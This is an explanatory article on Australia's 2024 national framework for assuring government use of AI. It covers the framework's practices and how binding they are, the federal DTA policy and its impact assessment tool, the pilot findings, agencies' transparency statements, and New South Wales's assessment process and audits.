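# Australia's National Framework for the Assurance of Artificial Intelligence in Government

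## What the framework says and where it came from

The *National framework for the assurance of artificial intelligence in government* (2024) is an agreement among Australia's federal, state and territory governments on how to check that their own use of AI is safe and lawful. All nine governments wrote it, and ministers endorsed it in Darwin on 21 June 2024. It covers AI that governments build, buy or run, and applies to private companies only as suppliers. Its core is 27 numbered practices, grouped under eight ethical principles that the federal government had published in 2019. It also has five supporting mechanisms, called cornerstones. Each government writes its own detailed rules.

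AI assurance means checking, and showing by evidence, that an AI system works as intended, is lawful and has someone managing its risks. Officials assess each use case, which is one application of AI to one task, rather than the software as a whole. A language model that drafts a newsletter in one office and summarises child protection files in another has two use cases, and the second needs far more scrutiny.

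### Why nine governments needed an agreement

Australia has a federal government, six states and two self-governing territories. The federal government runs the tax system and most welfare payments, while the states and territories run public hospitals, schools and police. Each government buys its own software and manages its own public servants, largely under its own laws, so a federal rule about AI in federal agencies doesn't apply to a state hospital.

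The governments settle shared questions of this kind in the Data and Digital Ministers Meeting. Under its *Terms of Reference*, a federal minister chairs the forum, each Australian government and New Zealand has one ministerial representative, and ministers decide by consensus wherever possible. The terms provide no way to enforce a decision against a government that later ignores it. The forum reports to National Cabinet, where the prime minister meets the state and territory leaders. According to the Darwin communiqué (Data and Digital Ministers Meeting, 2024), seven of the nine governments sent ministers, South Australia and Tasmania sent officials, and New Zealand was not a party.

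Ministers gave public trust as their main reason for acting. In October 2023 the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet had reported that trust in AI was low, and that building it would be a key condition for governments to adopt the technology. *National Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Government*, the joint release by Gallagher, Husic and Dib, follows the same reasoning. Katy Gallagher, the federal finance minister, called community trust "crucial" to bringing AI into existing services, and said people moving around the country should not have to anticipate differences in how governments use AI. Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, discussed the agreement alongside Robodebt, a federal scheme that used automated income averaging to claim debts from welfare recipients, many of whom owed nothing. A royal commission had treated that scheme as a warning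 about automation and AI.

The framework is partly meant to support adoption, because ministers wanted to use more AI and thought the public would not accept it without assurance. That motive is reasonable, but it assumes that people will trust government AI more once governments have agreed on how to check it. This assumption is untested, and the framework includes no plan to test it.

### From the first decision to the final text

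On 23 June 2023, the Data and Digital Ministers Meeting (2023) agreed to "work towards a nationally consistent approach" to safe and ethical government use of AI. A working group of officials from all the jurisdictions, chaired by the federal and New South Wales governments, carried out the work. The group used New South Wales's existing AI assessment process as its baseline, according to the Digital Transformation Agency (2024), which oversees the federal government's own use of AI. In September, the Data and Digital Ministers Meeting (2023) added principles that committed governments to collaborate, align their approaches and keep improving them as the technology changed.

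On 23 February 2024, the Data and Digital Ministers Meeting (2024) in Sydney agreed to an initial framework with "common assurance processes". The federal Department of Finance later released the text under freedom of information law. The *Initial National Framework for AI Assurance* says that "jurisdictions are expected to implement these processes and principles". It was meant to hold AI projects across the country to a similar standard of risk assessment and to stop governments spending money on separate versions of the same thing. Governments could still use judgement in fitting the processes to local conditions, and they could adapt the principles.

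Four months later, the final text no longer included the expectation to implement. Under it, governments develop their own policies and guidance to suit their laws, policies and operations, and align with a shared set of practices. The initial framework had one part on the principles and another on "national processes for AI assurance". The cornerstones and practices replaced the second part.

Some of the detail also became vaguer. The initial privacy steps included seeking advice from the privacy commissioner and writing a privacy management plan. The equivalent practice in the final text mentions privacy impact assessments, which "may assist", and advice from "subject matter experts" where necessary. The initial security check covered foreign ownership of or influence over a system, misinformation and disinformation, and democratic integrity. The final security practice names none of these.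 It covers security law, supply chains and limits on staff access. The initial data governance check included Indigenous data sovereignty, the claim of Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander peoples to control data about themselves. The closest the final version comes is listing a separate federal framework on Indigenous data among its resources.

The practices draw on existing government guidance and on a 2023 guide to the ethics principles by the Gradient Institute, a research organisation, and CSIRO, the national science agency. The Gradient Institute's *National framework for the assurance of AI in government* also notes this.

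### What counts as AI

The framework takes its definition of an AI system from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members had approved a revised version in November 2023. It defines an AI system as a machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". The system does this to meet an objective, which may be explicit or implicit. Its outputs can be predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, and they can influence a physical or virtual environment. Systems differ in how autonomous they are and how much they adapt once in use.

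What counts as AI under this definition depends largely on the word "infers". A spreadsheet that applies a fixed formula does not obviously infer anything, and a simple averaging calculation like Robodebt's might well fall outside the definition despite the harm it did. Officials may find it hard to tell whether a new piece of software is covered.

The framework suggests that governments give staff practical triggers for assurance. Assurance could apply when the project team identifies that a product uses AI, when a vendor describes it as using AI, or when users, the public or other stakeholders believe that it does. Under the last trigger, public suspicion could be enough to start an assessment of a product, whether or not it uses AI. The triggers are broad enough that a vendor's marketing could bring ordinary software under review. But they still depend on somebody noticing, so an AI feature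 that a supplier adds to an office program in a routine update would not trigger assurance if nobody remarked on it.

### The five cornerstones

The Digital Transformation Agency describes the cornerstones as mechanisms that governments often have already and that make assurance easier to carry out.

The framework begins with governance, and says governments should adapt their existing lines of responsibility to cover AI so that agency leaders can see which uses they are accountable for. Policy or business staff should lead AI projects, with support from technologists, because the problems span privacy, human rights, audit, procurement and other fields. *National Framework for the Assurance of AI in Government* (Burrett, Gordon and Chui, 2024), a commentary from the law firm MinterEllison, suggests this might be a change for some agencies. The framework also says leaders should give staff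 the training and resources to use AI lawfully, judge its outputs and report risks.

The second cornerstone is data governance, because a model's output is only as good as its data. Governments should keep datasets that are authenticated, reliable, accurate and representative, and handle them as the relevant legislation requires.

Under the risk-based approach, officials assess each use case separately and keep the administrative burden low where the risk is low. They should reassess a system whenever it moves between the four phases of its life cycle, which the OECD defines as design, data and models; verification and validation; deployment; and operation and monitoring. For high-risk settings, governments should "consider" oversight bodies such as an AI risk committee or an external reviewer, and they should plan for the risks of obsolete systems. The framework has no risk scale or list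 of high-risk uses. Risk depends on the specifics of the case, such as the field of work and the kind of data, so two governments could follow the framework and still put the same system in different risk categories.

The fourth cornerstone is standards. Governments should align with published standards where practical, and the framework names three from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC: 42001 on AI management systems, 23894 on AI risk management and 38507 on what AI means for an organisation's governance.

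Procurement may matter most in daily practice, because agencies that buy AI depend on the supplier for much of what they know about it. Contracts may need to set out who is accountable for what, give the agency access to relevant information, and require proof of performance testing throughout the system's life. Governments should consider whether a vendor can support a review after an incident or complaint, and should have knowledge transferred to their own staff to avoid being locked in to one supplier. The framework acknowledges that agencies may have to weigh a product's benefits against the difficulty of assuring it, and leaves that decision to be made for each use case according to its "tolerance threshold".

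### The principles and the 27 practices

The practices follow the order of the AI Ethics Principles, which CSIRO's Data61 unit and the federal industry department developed. The government published the principles in November 2019, after a discussion paper and more than 130 submissions. InnovationAus, a technology policy news site, reported at the time that they were "aspirational" and entirely voluntary. They were meant for businesses as well as governments, but the December 2025 update of the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Australia's AI Ethics Principles* (2019) describes them in the past tense and refers industry to newer guidance built around six practices. The national framework is still structured around the original eight principles.

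The table gives all 27 practices in brief, with the verb that governs each one's opening sentence.

| Principle | Its aim | Practices | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Human, societal and environmental wellbeing | AI benefits people, society and the environment | 1.1 Document intentions; 1.2 Consult with stakeholders; 1.3 Assess impact | should |
| 2. Human-centred values | AI respects rights, diversity and autonomy | 2.1 Respect legal protections for human rights; 2.2 Involve people from varied backgrounds; 2.3 Allow for the needs of every user, including people with disability | 2.1 will; others should |
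| 3. Fairness | AI is accessible and does not discriminate unfairly | 3.1 Work out what fairness means for the use case; 3.2 Obey anti-discrimination law; 3.3 Use good data and sound algorithms | 3.2 will; others should |
| 4. Privacy protection and security | AI respects privacy and protects data | 4.1 Obey privacy law; 4.2 Use personal information only where the use case needs it; 4.3 Keep systems and their data safe from intruders | 4.1 will; others should |
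| 5. Reliability and safety | AI reliably does what it is for | 5.1 Train and validate on suitable data; 5.2 Try the system on a small scale first; 5.3 Test how well it performs; 5.4 Keep watching it in use; 5.5 Be ready to switch it off | should |
| 6. Transparency and explainability | People know when AI significantly affects them or is dealing with them | 6.1 Tell people about AI use and keep a register of it; 6.2 Keep good records; 6.3 Explain how a system reaches its outcomes; 6.4 Train frontline staff to give such explanations | should |
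| 7. Contestability | People can challenge a use or an outcome in good time | 7.1 Understand legal obligations; 7.2 Communicate rights and protections clearly | 7.1 will; 7.2 should |
| 8. Accountability | Identifiable people answer for the system, with human oversight | 8.1 Settle who answers for what; 8.2 Teach staff their duties and the system's limits; 8.3 Encourage open talk about risk; 8.4 Take responsibility for all outputs and do not lean on AI too heavily | 8.4 must; others should |

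Several practices bear directly on safety, covering a system from trial to shutdown. After a small pilot, governments should test and verify performance (5.3). The framework mentions conformity assessments, performance testing and red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system fail. It also includes "reinforcement from human feedback", which is odd because that is normally a way of training a model on people's ratings, not a way of testing one. The practice sets no pass mark and doesn't require testers to be independent of the project team.

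Once a system is running, governments should monitor it continuously (5.4). Monitoring should cover how staff use the system and how it affects people and the environment, as well as its technical performance, because staff can misuse a system that scores well on every technical measure. It should also include feedback from the people affected.

If monitoring finds a problem that nobody can resolve, governments should be ready to disengage the system quickly and safely (5.5). The examples are all security failures: a data breach, unauthorised access and a compromised system. Agencies should consider such cases in their continuity and security plans. A system that makes wrong decisions about people without obvious signs of failure would seem to call for the same response, but the framework does not list this case or specify who should have the authority to switch a system off.

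Under Practice 6.1, governments should tell users, and other people whom AI may affect, that they are using it. They should also keep a register of when they use AI, for what purpose and with what limitations. A register would let an auditor or a minister find out how many AI systems an agency has and which of them need attention. The framework does not require the register to be public, or specify whether each agency or each government should keep one.

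Practice 6.3 deals with systems whose workings nobody can fully explain. Governments should normally explain clearly and simply how a system reaches an outcome, including its inputs, test results and human oversight. Where that is not possible, they should weigh the system's benefits against the lack of explanation. If they go ahead, they should document their reasons and "apply heightened levels of oversight and control". The framework gives foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots, as an example of a "black box", so heightened oversight ought to be the norm for much of current AI. Each government decides what that oversight involves.

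Under the last practice, 8.4, governments remain responsible for every output of their AI systems and must make sure that someone flags and addresses the incorrect ones. They should therefore consider how much they rely on AI, because overreliance can lead staff to accept wrong or biased outputs and can disrupt an agency's work when a system fails. Overreliance also matters for practice 5.5, because an agency whose staff no longer know how to do a task without its AI system will find it harder to turn the system off.

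### How binding it is

Of the framework's 27 practices, 22 use "should" in their opening sentence, four use "will" and one uses "must". The four that use "will" cover human rights (2.1), discrimination (3.2), privacy (4.1) and administrative decisions (7.1), and each mainly commits governments to complying with obligations they would have even without the framework.

The choice between "must" and "should" is a weak guide to what is binding. Practices 4.3 and 6.2 also involve compliance with existing legislation, on data protection and record-keeping respectively, but they use "should", even though no agency may treat those laws as optional. "Must" also appears in the procurement cornerstone, which requires governments to evaluate whether their standard contract clauses cover the new risks of AI. Practice 8.4 is therefore the only practice that makes an unqualified demand about AI itself,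 and it doesn't give anyone in particular the duty of catching or reporting the errors.

Even the "should" practices are conditional. Under the framework, their application may differ between governments, and not every use case needs every practice applied in detail. The framework sets no deadline for governments to act, no duty to report progress and no sanction. A month after the agreement, the Victorian Government Solicitor's Office, which advises that state's public bodies, published *Prompt action* (2024). *Prompt action* fairly described the framework as "a useful guide and check" and warned that it did not replace other requirements, such as privacy obligations and state policy.

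The framework also has no review date, only a commitment to feed lessons into "future iterations". Ministers evidently had some update procedure in mind, because the bundle of June 2024 meeting papers that contains *Life-events based- checklist in myGov* (Data and Digital Ministers Meeting, 2024) includes an agenda item titled "Protocol for updating the National Framework". Later communiqués record no update. In August 2025 the Data and Digital Ministers Meeting (2025) discussed AI mainly as a way to raise productivity, and agreed to hold a workshop on adopting it. In February 2026 it made emerging technologies, including AI, a standing agenda item (Data and Digital Ministers Meeting, 2026), but its communiqué of 4 September does not mention AI (Data and Digital Ministers Meeting, 2026). Communiqués are summaries, so officials may have done more than they published.

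The framework can be criticised as too general to enforce. Burrett and colleagues write that it is less prescriptive than the European Union's AI Act, and that its success will depend on implementation, which may vary between governments and may need substantial investment. The lawyer Ryan Zahrai was blunter about a different document, the federal government's National AI Plan. In *Australia's National AI Plan looks good on paper* (Zahrai, 2025), he objected that the plan had no new binding duties and no clear enforcement powers, and saw few signs that government had learned from Robodebt. The first two objections apply at least as strongly to the national framework.

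The governments respond that they could not sensibly have written a more prescriptive framework. The Digital Transformation Agency points out that governments have different responsibilities and organise their services differently, and that population, geography and economy give each its own priorities. Jihad Dib, the New South Wales minister, added in the joint release that the scale and nature of AI developments are uncertain, and that principles can adapt where detailed rules might not. Both arguments have some merit. A testing rule from mid-2024 would probably have been out of date within a year, and a small territory cannot staff the review committees that a large state can.

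But while the argument justifies letting governments choose how to carry out assurance, it does much less to justify not requiring them to show that they have done so. A requirement to publish a register of AI uses, or to report to the other ministers once a year, would have left every government free to design its own process. The agency wrote that alignment with the framework offers "measurable confidence" that any government's use of AI fulfils the ethics principles. The framework contains no measure, so the only way to check whether a government's use of AI fulfils the principles is to look at what that government did next.

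## How the federal government applied it

The federal government put the national framework into effect by writing rules for its own agencies. The Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) issued the first version of the federal AI policy in September 2024 and a much stricter second version in December 2025. The first version let each agency decide how to govern its individual uses of AI. The second requires agencies to assess each use case before deploying it, name someone accountable for it, and tell the DTA if they rate it high-risk. This makes many of the framework's recommended practices mandatory for federal agencies. However, agencies have until 15 December 2026 to meet most of the new requirements, and the policy sets no penalty for ignoring them.

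### From two duties to many

Version 1.1 of the policy had two mandatory requirements. Agencies had to appoint an accountable official, and by February 2025 they had to publish a transparency statement, a web page explaining how the agency uses AI and with what safeguards. Under the Digital Transformation Agency's *Standard for accountable officials*, the official was accountable for carrying out the policy but not for the agency's use cases. An agency could therefore comply without anyone being accountable for a particular system, which practice 8.1 of the national framework is meant to prevent.

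Version 2.0 of the Digital Transformation Agency's *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government* (2025) took effect on 15 December 2025. The table lists its main duties alongside the framework practices that address similar matters.

| Duty on agencies | Due | Related practice |
|---|---|---|
| Name accountable officials | Already in force | 8.1 |
| Publish a transparency statement and review it every year | Already in force | 6.1 |
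| Adopt a strategic position on AI and tell staff about it | 15 June 2026 | None |
| Give each in-scope use case an owner | 15 December 2026 | 8.1 |
| Keep an internal register of those use cases and send it to the DTA every six months | 15 December 2026 | 6.1 |
| Train all staff in responsible use of AI | 15 December 2026 | 8.2 |
| Let staff and the public report safety concerns, and have a process for incidents | 15 December 2026 | 8.3 |
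| Start assessing new use cases | 15 December 2026 | 1.3 |
| Bring existing use cases under the policy | 30 April 2027 | 1.3 |

The first new duty to fall due was to have a strategic position on AI, which had little to do with assurance. Under the Digital Transformation Agency's *Strategy and oversight*, this position is meant to emphasise how an agency can find and take up opportunities to use AI. The duties that deal with risk were due six months later. The Digital Transformation Agency (2026) explained that it staged the duties to suit agencies' different operations and levels of experience. In early December 2026, an agency must therefore have an accountable official, an up-to-date transparency statement and a strategic position, and should have started on the remaining duties if practicable.

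The policy covers non-corporate Commonwealth entities, the departments and agencies that are legally part of the federal government. Corporate entities, which are legally separate, need not follow it, although the Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) encourages them to. The DTA's *Implementation* (2025) exempts the defence portfolio and the national intelligence community, which includes the security service ASIO and the intelligence work of the federal police. These bodies may adopt parts of the policy where national security allows. Secrecy is a good reason not to publish details of an intelligence system, but it is a weaker reason to exempt the system from an internal assessment, which could stay classified.

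The Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) has also written a technical standard, released in July 2025, for designing, testing and running AI systems. Digital Policy Alert, a site that tracks regulation, reports that the standard has "required" and "recommended" criteria. The DTA's *Preparedness and operations* "strongly" recommends the standard but does not require it, so even the required criteria apply only if an agency chooses to use the standard. Agencies must record in their registers whether each use case applies the standard fully, partly or not at all, which will show the DTA how many agencies followed the recommendation.

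### How an assessment works

The impact assessment tool is a questionnaire in 12 sections. Agencies may use their own process if it covers everything in the tool and produces the same or a higher risk rating. The DTA organised the tool around the ethics principles, so the practice numbers below show where the tool and the framework cover the same subjects.

A hypothetical welfare agency wants a model that ranks new benefit claims by how likely they are to contain errors, so that staff can check the highest-ranked claims by hand. Staff still decide every claim.

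The team begins at the design stage by working out whether the policy applies. Under the Digital Transformation Agency's *Guidance for the artificial intelligence impact assessment tool* (2025), a use case is in scope if it meets any one of five criteria:

- The use, misuse or failure of the AI could cause more than insignificant harm.
- The AI will materially influence administrative decisions.
- The public may deal directly with the AI, or feel significant effects from it, without human review.
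- The agency designed it to use personal, sensitive or security classified data.
- The DTA has declared it an elevated risk.

The ranking tool is in scope because it uses claimants' personal data, and probably also because it influences decisions. A grammar checker would normally be out of scope.

The personal data criterion makes the scope wide, because even a cheap model that a small team builds on claimants' records is automatically covered. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Pilot Australian Government artificial intelligence (AI) assurance framework* (2024), the draft of the tool, lacked this criterion and instead covered any project costing more than $10 million over its life.

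The exemption for experiments, however, has become looser. The draft did not exempt trials whose outputs would be the basis for service delivery or regulatory decisions. Under the rules published with the Digital Transformation Agency's *Appendix A*, an early experiment is exempt if it does not commit the agency to anything, risks no harm and creates no privacy or security risk. An agency that tested its ranking model on live claims would have to judge for itself whether the test could harm anyone.

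In sections 1 and 2, the team records who is responsible, what problem it wants to solve, who may be affected and the alternatives to AI (practices 1.1, 1.2 and 8.1). For the ranking tool, an obvious alternative is to check a random sample of claims. If the model finds no more errors than random checks do, it is not worth its risks. The guidance also suggests naming the person who can stop the system to prevent harm. This improves on the national framework, which does not specify who can do so, but the suggestion is optional.

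Section 3 is the initial risk rating (practice 1.3). An assessing officer rates the likelihood and consequence of eight risks: barriers to services, unfair discrimination, stereotyping, harm to people or the environment, privacy, data security, system security, and loss of public confidence. The officer rates inherent risk, which is the risk before the agency adds new safeguards. The highest of the eight ratings becomes the overall rating, and if people disagree about a rating, the officer should choose the higher one.

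Suppose the agency trained its model on past investigations, which had concentrated on migrants. The model might then send migrants' claims for checking more often and delay their payments. The officer rates the likelihood of this as "possible" and the consequence as "major". The matrix in the Digital Transformation Agency's *Risk assessment for use of AI*, which accompanied the first version of the policy, rates that combination as high risk. If the officer had called the consequence "moderate", the rating would have been medium and the mandatory duties for high-risk cases would not have applied. The guidance describes moderate discrimination as causing "noticeable harm" and major discrimination as causing "major, tangible harm". Careful officers could easily disagree about which describes a late benefit payment.

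If all eight risks are low, a second official, the approving officer, can end the assessment at section 4. Otherwise the team must complete the full assessment, change the project until every risk is low, or drop it. The ranking tool goes on to the full assessment.

| Section of the tool | What the team must work out | Practices |
|---|---|---|
| 5. Fairness | Does the model pick out one group's claims more often than their errors justify? | 3.1–3.3 |
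| 6. Reliability and safety | Do old claims suit the task, what test result is good enough, and who watches for decline? | 5.1–5.5 |
| 7. Privacy and security | May the agency use claimants' information for this purpose, and can it protect it? | 4.1–4.3 |
| 8. Transparency and explainability | Can staff explain why a claim ranked highly? | 6.1–6.4 |
| 9. Contestability | Will claimants learn that AI influenced their claim, and how to challenge it? | 7.1–7.2 |
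| 10. Human-centred values | Did people from varied backgrounds contribute, and does the use respect human rights? | 2.1–2.2 |
| 11. Accountability | Can the person deciding the claim disregard the ranking? | 8.1, 8.4 |

Some of the guidance is more concrete than the framework. It suggests that agencies set "specific, objective and verifiable" acceptance criteria in advance of testing, and plan to fix or disengage a system that misses its fairness thresholds as well as one with a security failure. But the team still chooses its own thresholds, and nobody outside the project has to run the tests.

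The contestability section would be the hardest for the ranking tool to meet. Agencies should notify people when AI materially influences an administrative action that has a legal or significant effect on them. Administrative action includes failing to make a decision, so a claimant whose payment is weeks late because of a manual check would seem to have a good case for notification. The agency could reply that the ranking only set the order of work.

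In section 12 the team lists its safeguards and rates the remaining risk. It must finish the assessment and apply the agreed safeguards before deployment. The Digital Transformation Agency's (DTA's) *AI use case impact assessment* sets further duties when the inherent risk is rated high, whatever safeguards the agency promises. The team must report the case to the accountable official, and a board or senior executive must govern it. If the agency goes ahead, it must notify the DTA and review the system at least every 12 months (practices 5.4 and 8.1). Any material change, such as using the ranking to suspend payments, requires checking and updating the assessment.

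The Digital Transformation Agency does not approve high-risk use cases. Its *Standard for accountability* describes notification as a way to develop safeguards and track high-risk uses across government, not to stop an agency from going ahead. The 2024 draft asked agencies to consider an external review if the risk was still high after safeguards. The final policy's duties for high-risk cases do not include that step, so the agency that wants the system also rates its risk, decides what safeguards are enough and authorises its use.

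### What the pilot found

Before making assessments mandatory, the Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) tested the draft tool with 21 volunteer agencies from September to November 2024. The agencies reported 43 assessments, according to the DTA's *Context, data and rationale*, and 16 of the agencies returned 23 surveys. In 13 surveys, respondents rated the tool four out of five for usefulness in ensuring responsible use of AI. Eight were neutral, two did not find it useful, and none gave it five. In 15 surveys, respondents said the tool had identified risks that existing processes would have missed. About half said it had helped to manage such risks, and about two in five said it had led to changes in the project.

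The initial risk rating caused the most difficulty, and 43% of survey responses named it as a challenge. The draft required officers to rate each risk after allowing for safeguards, so they had to judge the risk and the safeguards at the same time. Participants told the Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) that assessing officers "don't know what they don't know". Legal review was the other main obstacle, according to the DTA's *Findings and recommendations*, because agency lawyers needed weeks and wanted to know exactly what they were signing off. None of the 14 assessments that went beyond the initial stage was complete when the pilot ended.

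In response, the DTA changed the tool so that officers rate inherent risk and state whether their agency has sought legal advice and on what subject. Agencies can also use an equivalent internal process, because larger agencies had complained that the draft duplicated their work. The DTA dropped the name "assurance framework" so that staff would see the tool as an addition to their existing risk processes.

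The surveys are decent evidence that staff can use the form and that it makes them think of things they would otherwise have missed. The reported changes to projects are the most persuasive result, because they describe something people did. The surveys cannot show that the ratings were right, because the DTA studied how agencies completed the assessments, not their content, and most participants chose simple, low-risk projects. The DTA acknowledged that some agencies may have rated risky uses as low-risk because they did not understand the risks, and an officer who made that mistake might still have praised the tool. A better test would have been to give several agencies the same use case and compare their ratings.

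The DTA also concluded that the pilot gave no strong evidence for central oversight of high-risk uses, since participants reported only two. But a short, voluntary trial of mostly easy cases was unlikely to produce such evidence. The DTA left open the possibility of revisiting the question if the number of higher-risk uses grows.

### What the public can see

Agencies do not have to publish their assessments or registers, so outsiders learn what an agency does with AI mainly from its transparency statement. Weatherall, Bello y Villarino and Sinclair (2026), in *AI Transparency in Practice*, examined how well the statements worked under version 1.1. They started in August 2025 with a list of federal bodies from the information commissioner's office and matched 198 to websites. They ran automated searches across government web addresses, then automated and manual searches of the bodies' own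 sites. After additions from the DTA, they had 110 statements, some of them voluntary.

The statements were harder to find than they should have been. The DTA recommends that agencies link to their statements from the site-wide menu, as they often do for privacy policies, but very few did. There was no central list of the statements or of the agencies that had to publish them.

In November 2025 the DTA gave the researchers a list of 92 entities. The researchers understood that these were all the bodies the DTA considered bound by the policy, and that all of them were compliant. One was an agency that had closed in 2014, and the researchers could find no website or statement for it. Five others were parliamentary bodies that they considered outside the policy. The list left out 23 bodies that had published statements. The researchers also found no statement from another 30 bodies that the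 policy might cover.

Neither count shows how many agencies broke the rule. The DTA's list looks more like a record of statements received than a check of every agency that owed one. But 30 breaches is probably too high, because that figure includes corporate entities such as the Reserve Bank and the National Disability Insurance Agency, which the policy encourages but does not require to comply. It is worrying that the policy does not bind the disability agency, which makes decisions about support that a great many people depend on.

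The content of the statements varied widely. Fourteen of the 110 bodies said they did not use AI, and the researchers could not tell whether another five did. Eleven statements did not mention an accountable official, and 14 did not address human oversight. A further 19 repeated or paraphrased the DTA's wording. The Treasury, for example, ruled out only uses in which people deal directly with AI, or are significantly affected by it, "without human intervention". This wording leaves unclear whether the Treasury keeps AI away from the public or lets it affect people under supervision. IP Australia, by contrast, described a fully automated trade mark checking tool that the public uses directly.

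Weatherall and colleagues put much of the blame on the Digital Transformation Agency's *Standard for AI transparency statements*, which combines several questions and did not require agencies to list individual use cases. The DTA's own *AI transparency statement*, for example, discloses that the agency uses AI to assess applications and make recommendations to a human decision-maker, but leaves the details in an internal register. Under Version 2.0, agencies produce far more information about each use case but do not have to describe any of it in their statements. An agency that publishes a poor statement faces no set consequence, and the researchers note that courts are reluctant to enforce a policy as they would a law. Privacy law will go somewhat further from 10 December 2026, when many agencies must publish information about automated decisions in their privacy policies.

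The APS AI Tracker, a public website, has recorded agencies' changes to their statements since November 2025. An AI model writes its summaries, which are not always consistent. For example, its *Department of Social Services* page describes the department's use case register as "substantially implemented" in July 2026 but still in development in September. The details that follow should also be read with caution.

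The APS AI Tracker's *Department of Education* records that on 7 October 2026 the department changed a statement that it did not use AI for automated decision-making. The statement now says that the department does not use AI to make *final* decisions, and discloses that AI supports decision-making. The Department of Veterans' Affairs, which is in the defence portfolio and publishes voluntarily, appeared to make the opposite change on 30 October. The APS AI Tracker's *Department of Veterans' Affairs* records a new promise that it "does not and will not use AI to make decisions". The same update disclosed software that extracts information from emails to help sort claims. This software is fairly similar to the invented ranking tool, and a promise that people make the decisions is little guide to how much such software influences them.

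Auditors and parliamentary committees can investigate the practices these statements describe. In February 2025 the Australian National Audit Office reported on the governance of AI at the Australian Taxation Office, and Parliament's public accounts committee published *Proceed with Caution*, on AI across the public sector. The Digital Transformation Agency said it would consider both reports when revising the impact assessment tool. Both appeared ten months before version 2.0 took effect, so they cannot show whether agencies are carrying out its assessments properly.

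## How the states and territories applied it

The states and territories have mostly built on their own rules. New South Wales has required agencies to assess AI projects since 2022. Western Australia's policy, published three months before ministers endorsed the national framework, borrowed from the New South Wales rules. Several governments have since cited the framework or aligned their wording with it. But they rate risk differently and send different systems to outside reviewers, so the same AI system can get close scrutiny in one state and very little in another.

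### New South Wales

New South Wales adopted an AI ethics policy in 2020, according to GovInsider's *Australia's national policy for ethical use of AI starts to take shape*. From March 2022 it also required agencies to assess custom-built AI systems before deploying them. A few weeks earlier, the state ombudsman had revealed that Revenue NSW, which collects taxes and fines, had unlawfully used an automated system to recover debts between 2016 and 2019, iTnews reported in *NSW gov AI projects to face new risk regime*. The system had no human oversight and sometimes emptied the bank accounts of vulnerable people.

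The state also set up an AI Review Committee of outside experts and public servants. Brookes reported in *NSW govt to refresh AI framework* that the committee passed a dozen high-value or high-risk projects in its first year, and that every one needed changes to pass. One was a facial matching project meant to speed up checks on people who work with children. The changes suggest that outside review made a difference, although counting them doesn't show how serious the problems were.

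Shortly after the Darwin meeting, New South Wales built its AI assessment into its existing oversight of digital projects. Under the 2024 rules in the NSW Government's *New AI Framework upholds safe use of transformative technology*, the state's AI review committee considered projects that cost more than $5 million and carried higher risk. Agencies could also refer a project if its risk was still high after all safeguards, according to Australian Government Architecture's *NSW artificial intelligence assessment framework*.

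A much larger revision followed in January 2026. The old assessment took upwards of 40 hours, and agencies rated their own risk. In Digital NSW's *AI for public servants*, an official who worked on the replacement says the new one takes 15 minutes and calculates the rating itself. Project sponsors, technical leads and data governance leads complete it in a spreadsheet, which Digital NSW's *NSW Artificial Intelligence Assessment Framework* (2024), a page since updated for the redesign, describes in four steps:

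1. The team confirms that it has the right expertise and records what the system does and who is responsible for it.
2. It answers 16 questions. The spreadsheet then produces a risk level and a list of mandatory checks, such as a privacy or human rights impact assessment.
3. It can answer further questions to find more risks and suitable safeguards. This step is optional but recommended.
4. It records who signed off and files the result. High-risk and critical-risk uses go into the agency's AI register and to the review committee.

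The team must repeat the assessment if the system's features, data, purpose or role in decisions change.

CSIRO's Data61 unit, which helped with the redesign, explains the scoring in *Building trust in government AI*. The tool separates intrinsic risks from design risks. Intrinsic risks come from the task and would exist even if a person did it. They depend on the purpose, the people affected and whether anyone could undo the harm. Design risks come from choices about the system, such as how much it does without a human, how sensitive its data is and whether people can get a mistake corrected. Tasks that inherently involve health, safety or fundamental rights are high-risk by default. The tool also checks for dangerous combinations, such as sensitive data with no means of redress, before it adds up a total score, so a good answer on one question shouldn't cancel out a serious problem elsewhere.

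Apolitical's *New South Wales AI Assessment Framework* argues that this design makes agencies less likely to underestimate what a system needs, because they cannot choose their own rating. However, the rating still depends on answers supplied by the project team. CSIRO tested the logic on more than 2,400 use cases, including 20 reference cases with known risk levels. It reports that the tool consistently identified high-risk cases but gives no error rate. The test also could not show whether busy officials will describe their own systems accurately.

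Under the redesign, agencies must now refer every system that the tool rates as high or critical risk to an outside committee, whatever the system costs, according to Digital NSW's *AI Review Committee*. Ed Santow, a former federal human rights commissioner, chairs the committee. Its other members include academics, a privacy officer from an insurance company and an assistant police commissioner. The committee's advice is not binding.

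In July 2026 New South Wales replaced its ethics policy with an AI Operational Policy. Gliddon (2026), in *NSW govt issues AI Operational Policy*, reports that agencies must appoint an accountable official, register every AI use case and follow Australia's eight AI Ethics Principles. The state had previously used five principles of its own. Two years earlier, it had co-chaired the group that built the national framework around the eight principles.

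The new policy excludes standard automation that follows predefined logic and does not generate predictions or recommendations for decisions. If the Revenue NSW debt system worked by fixed rules, a similar system might fall outside the policy today.

### What auditors and the privacy regulator found and advised

The Audit Office of NSW's *Internal controls and governance 2026* examined how well 10 large agencies followed these rules, choosing those with the most AI use or the most to gain from it. Of the 15 projects it selected, 13 had been through the state's assessment and the other two predated it. Four projects had no cyber risk assessment. All 10 agencies kept an AI register, but four registers listed only the uses that had gone through the state's assessment, so those agencies had no complete list of their AI.

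Thirteen out of 15 is a good result for a mandatory process, although smaller agencies may do worse. The auditors reported whether agencies had completed the assessments but did not judge whether the ratings were right. The process is weaker for older systems. In 2025 the auditor suggested that Revenue NSW reassess its automation and AI tools but acknowledged that no rule required this, according to iTnews' *Revenue NSW directed to document its AI risk*. The 2026 report recommends that agencies assess all required AI systems by 30 June 2027.

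The auditors also assessed agencies against the national framework, while noting that it is not mandatory for the state's public sector. All 10 agencies had considered who was accountable for AI, but only one had considered AI-specific risks in procurement, which is one of the framework's cornerstones. This is the most direct evidence of how far ordinary agencies have adopted the framework's optional parts, and it shows very little adoption in procurement.

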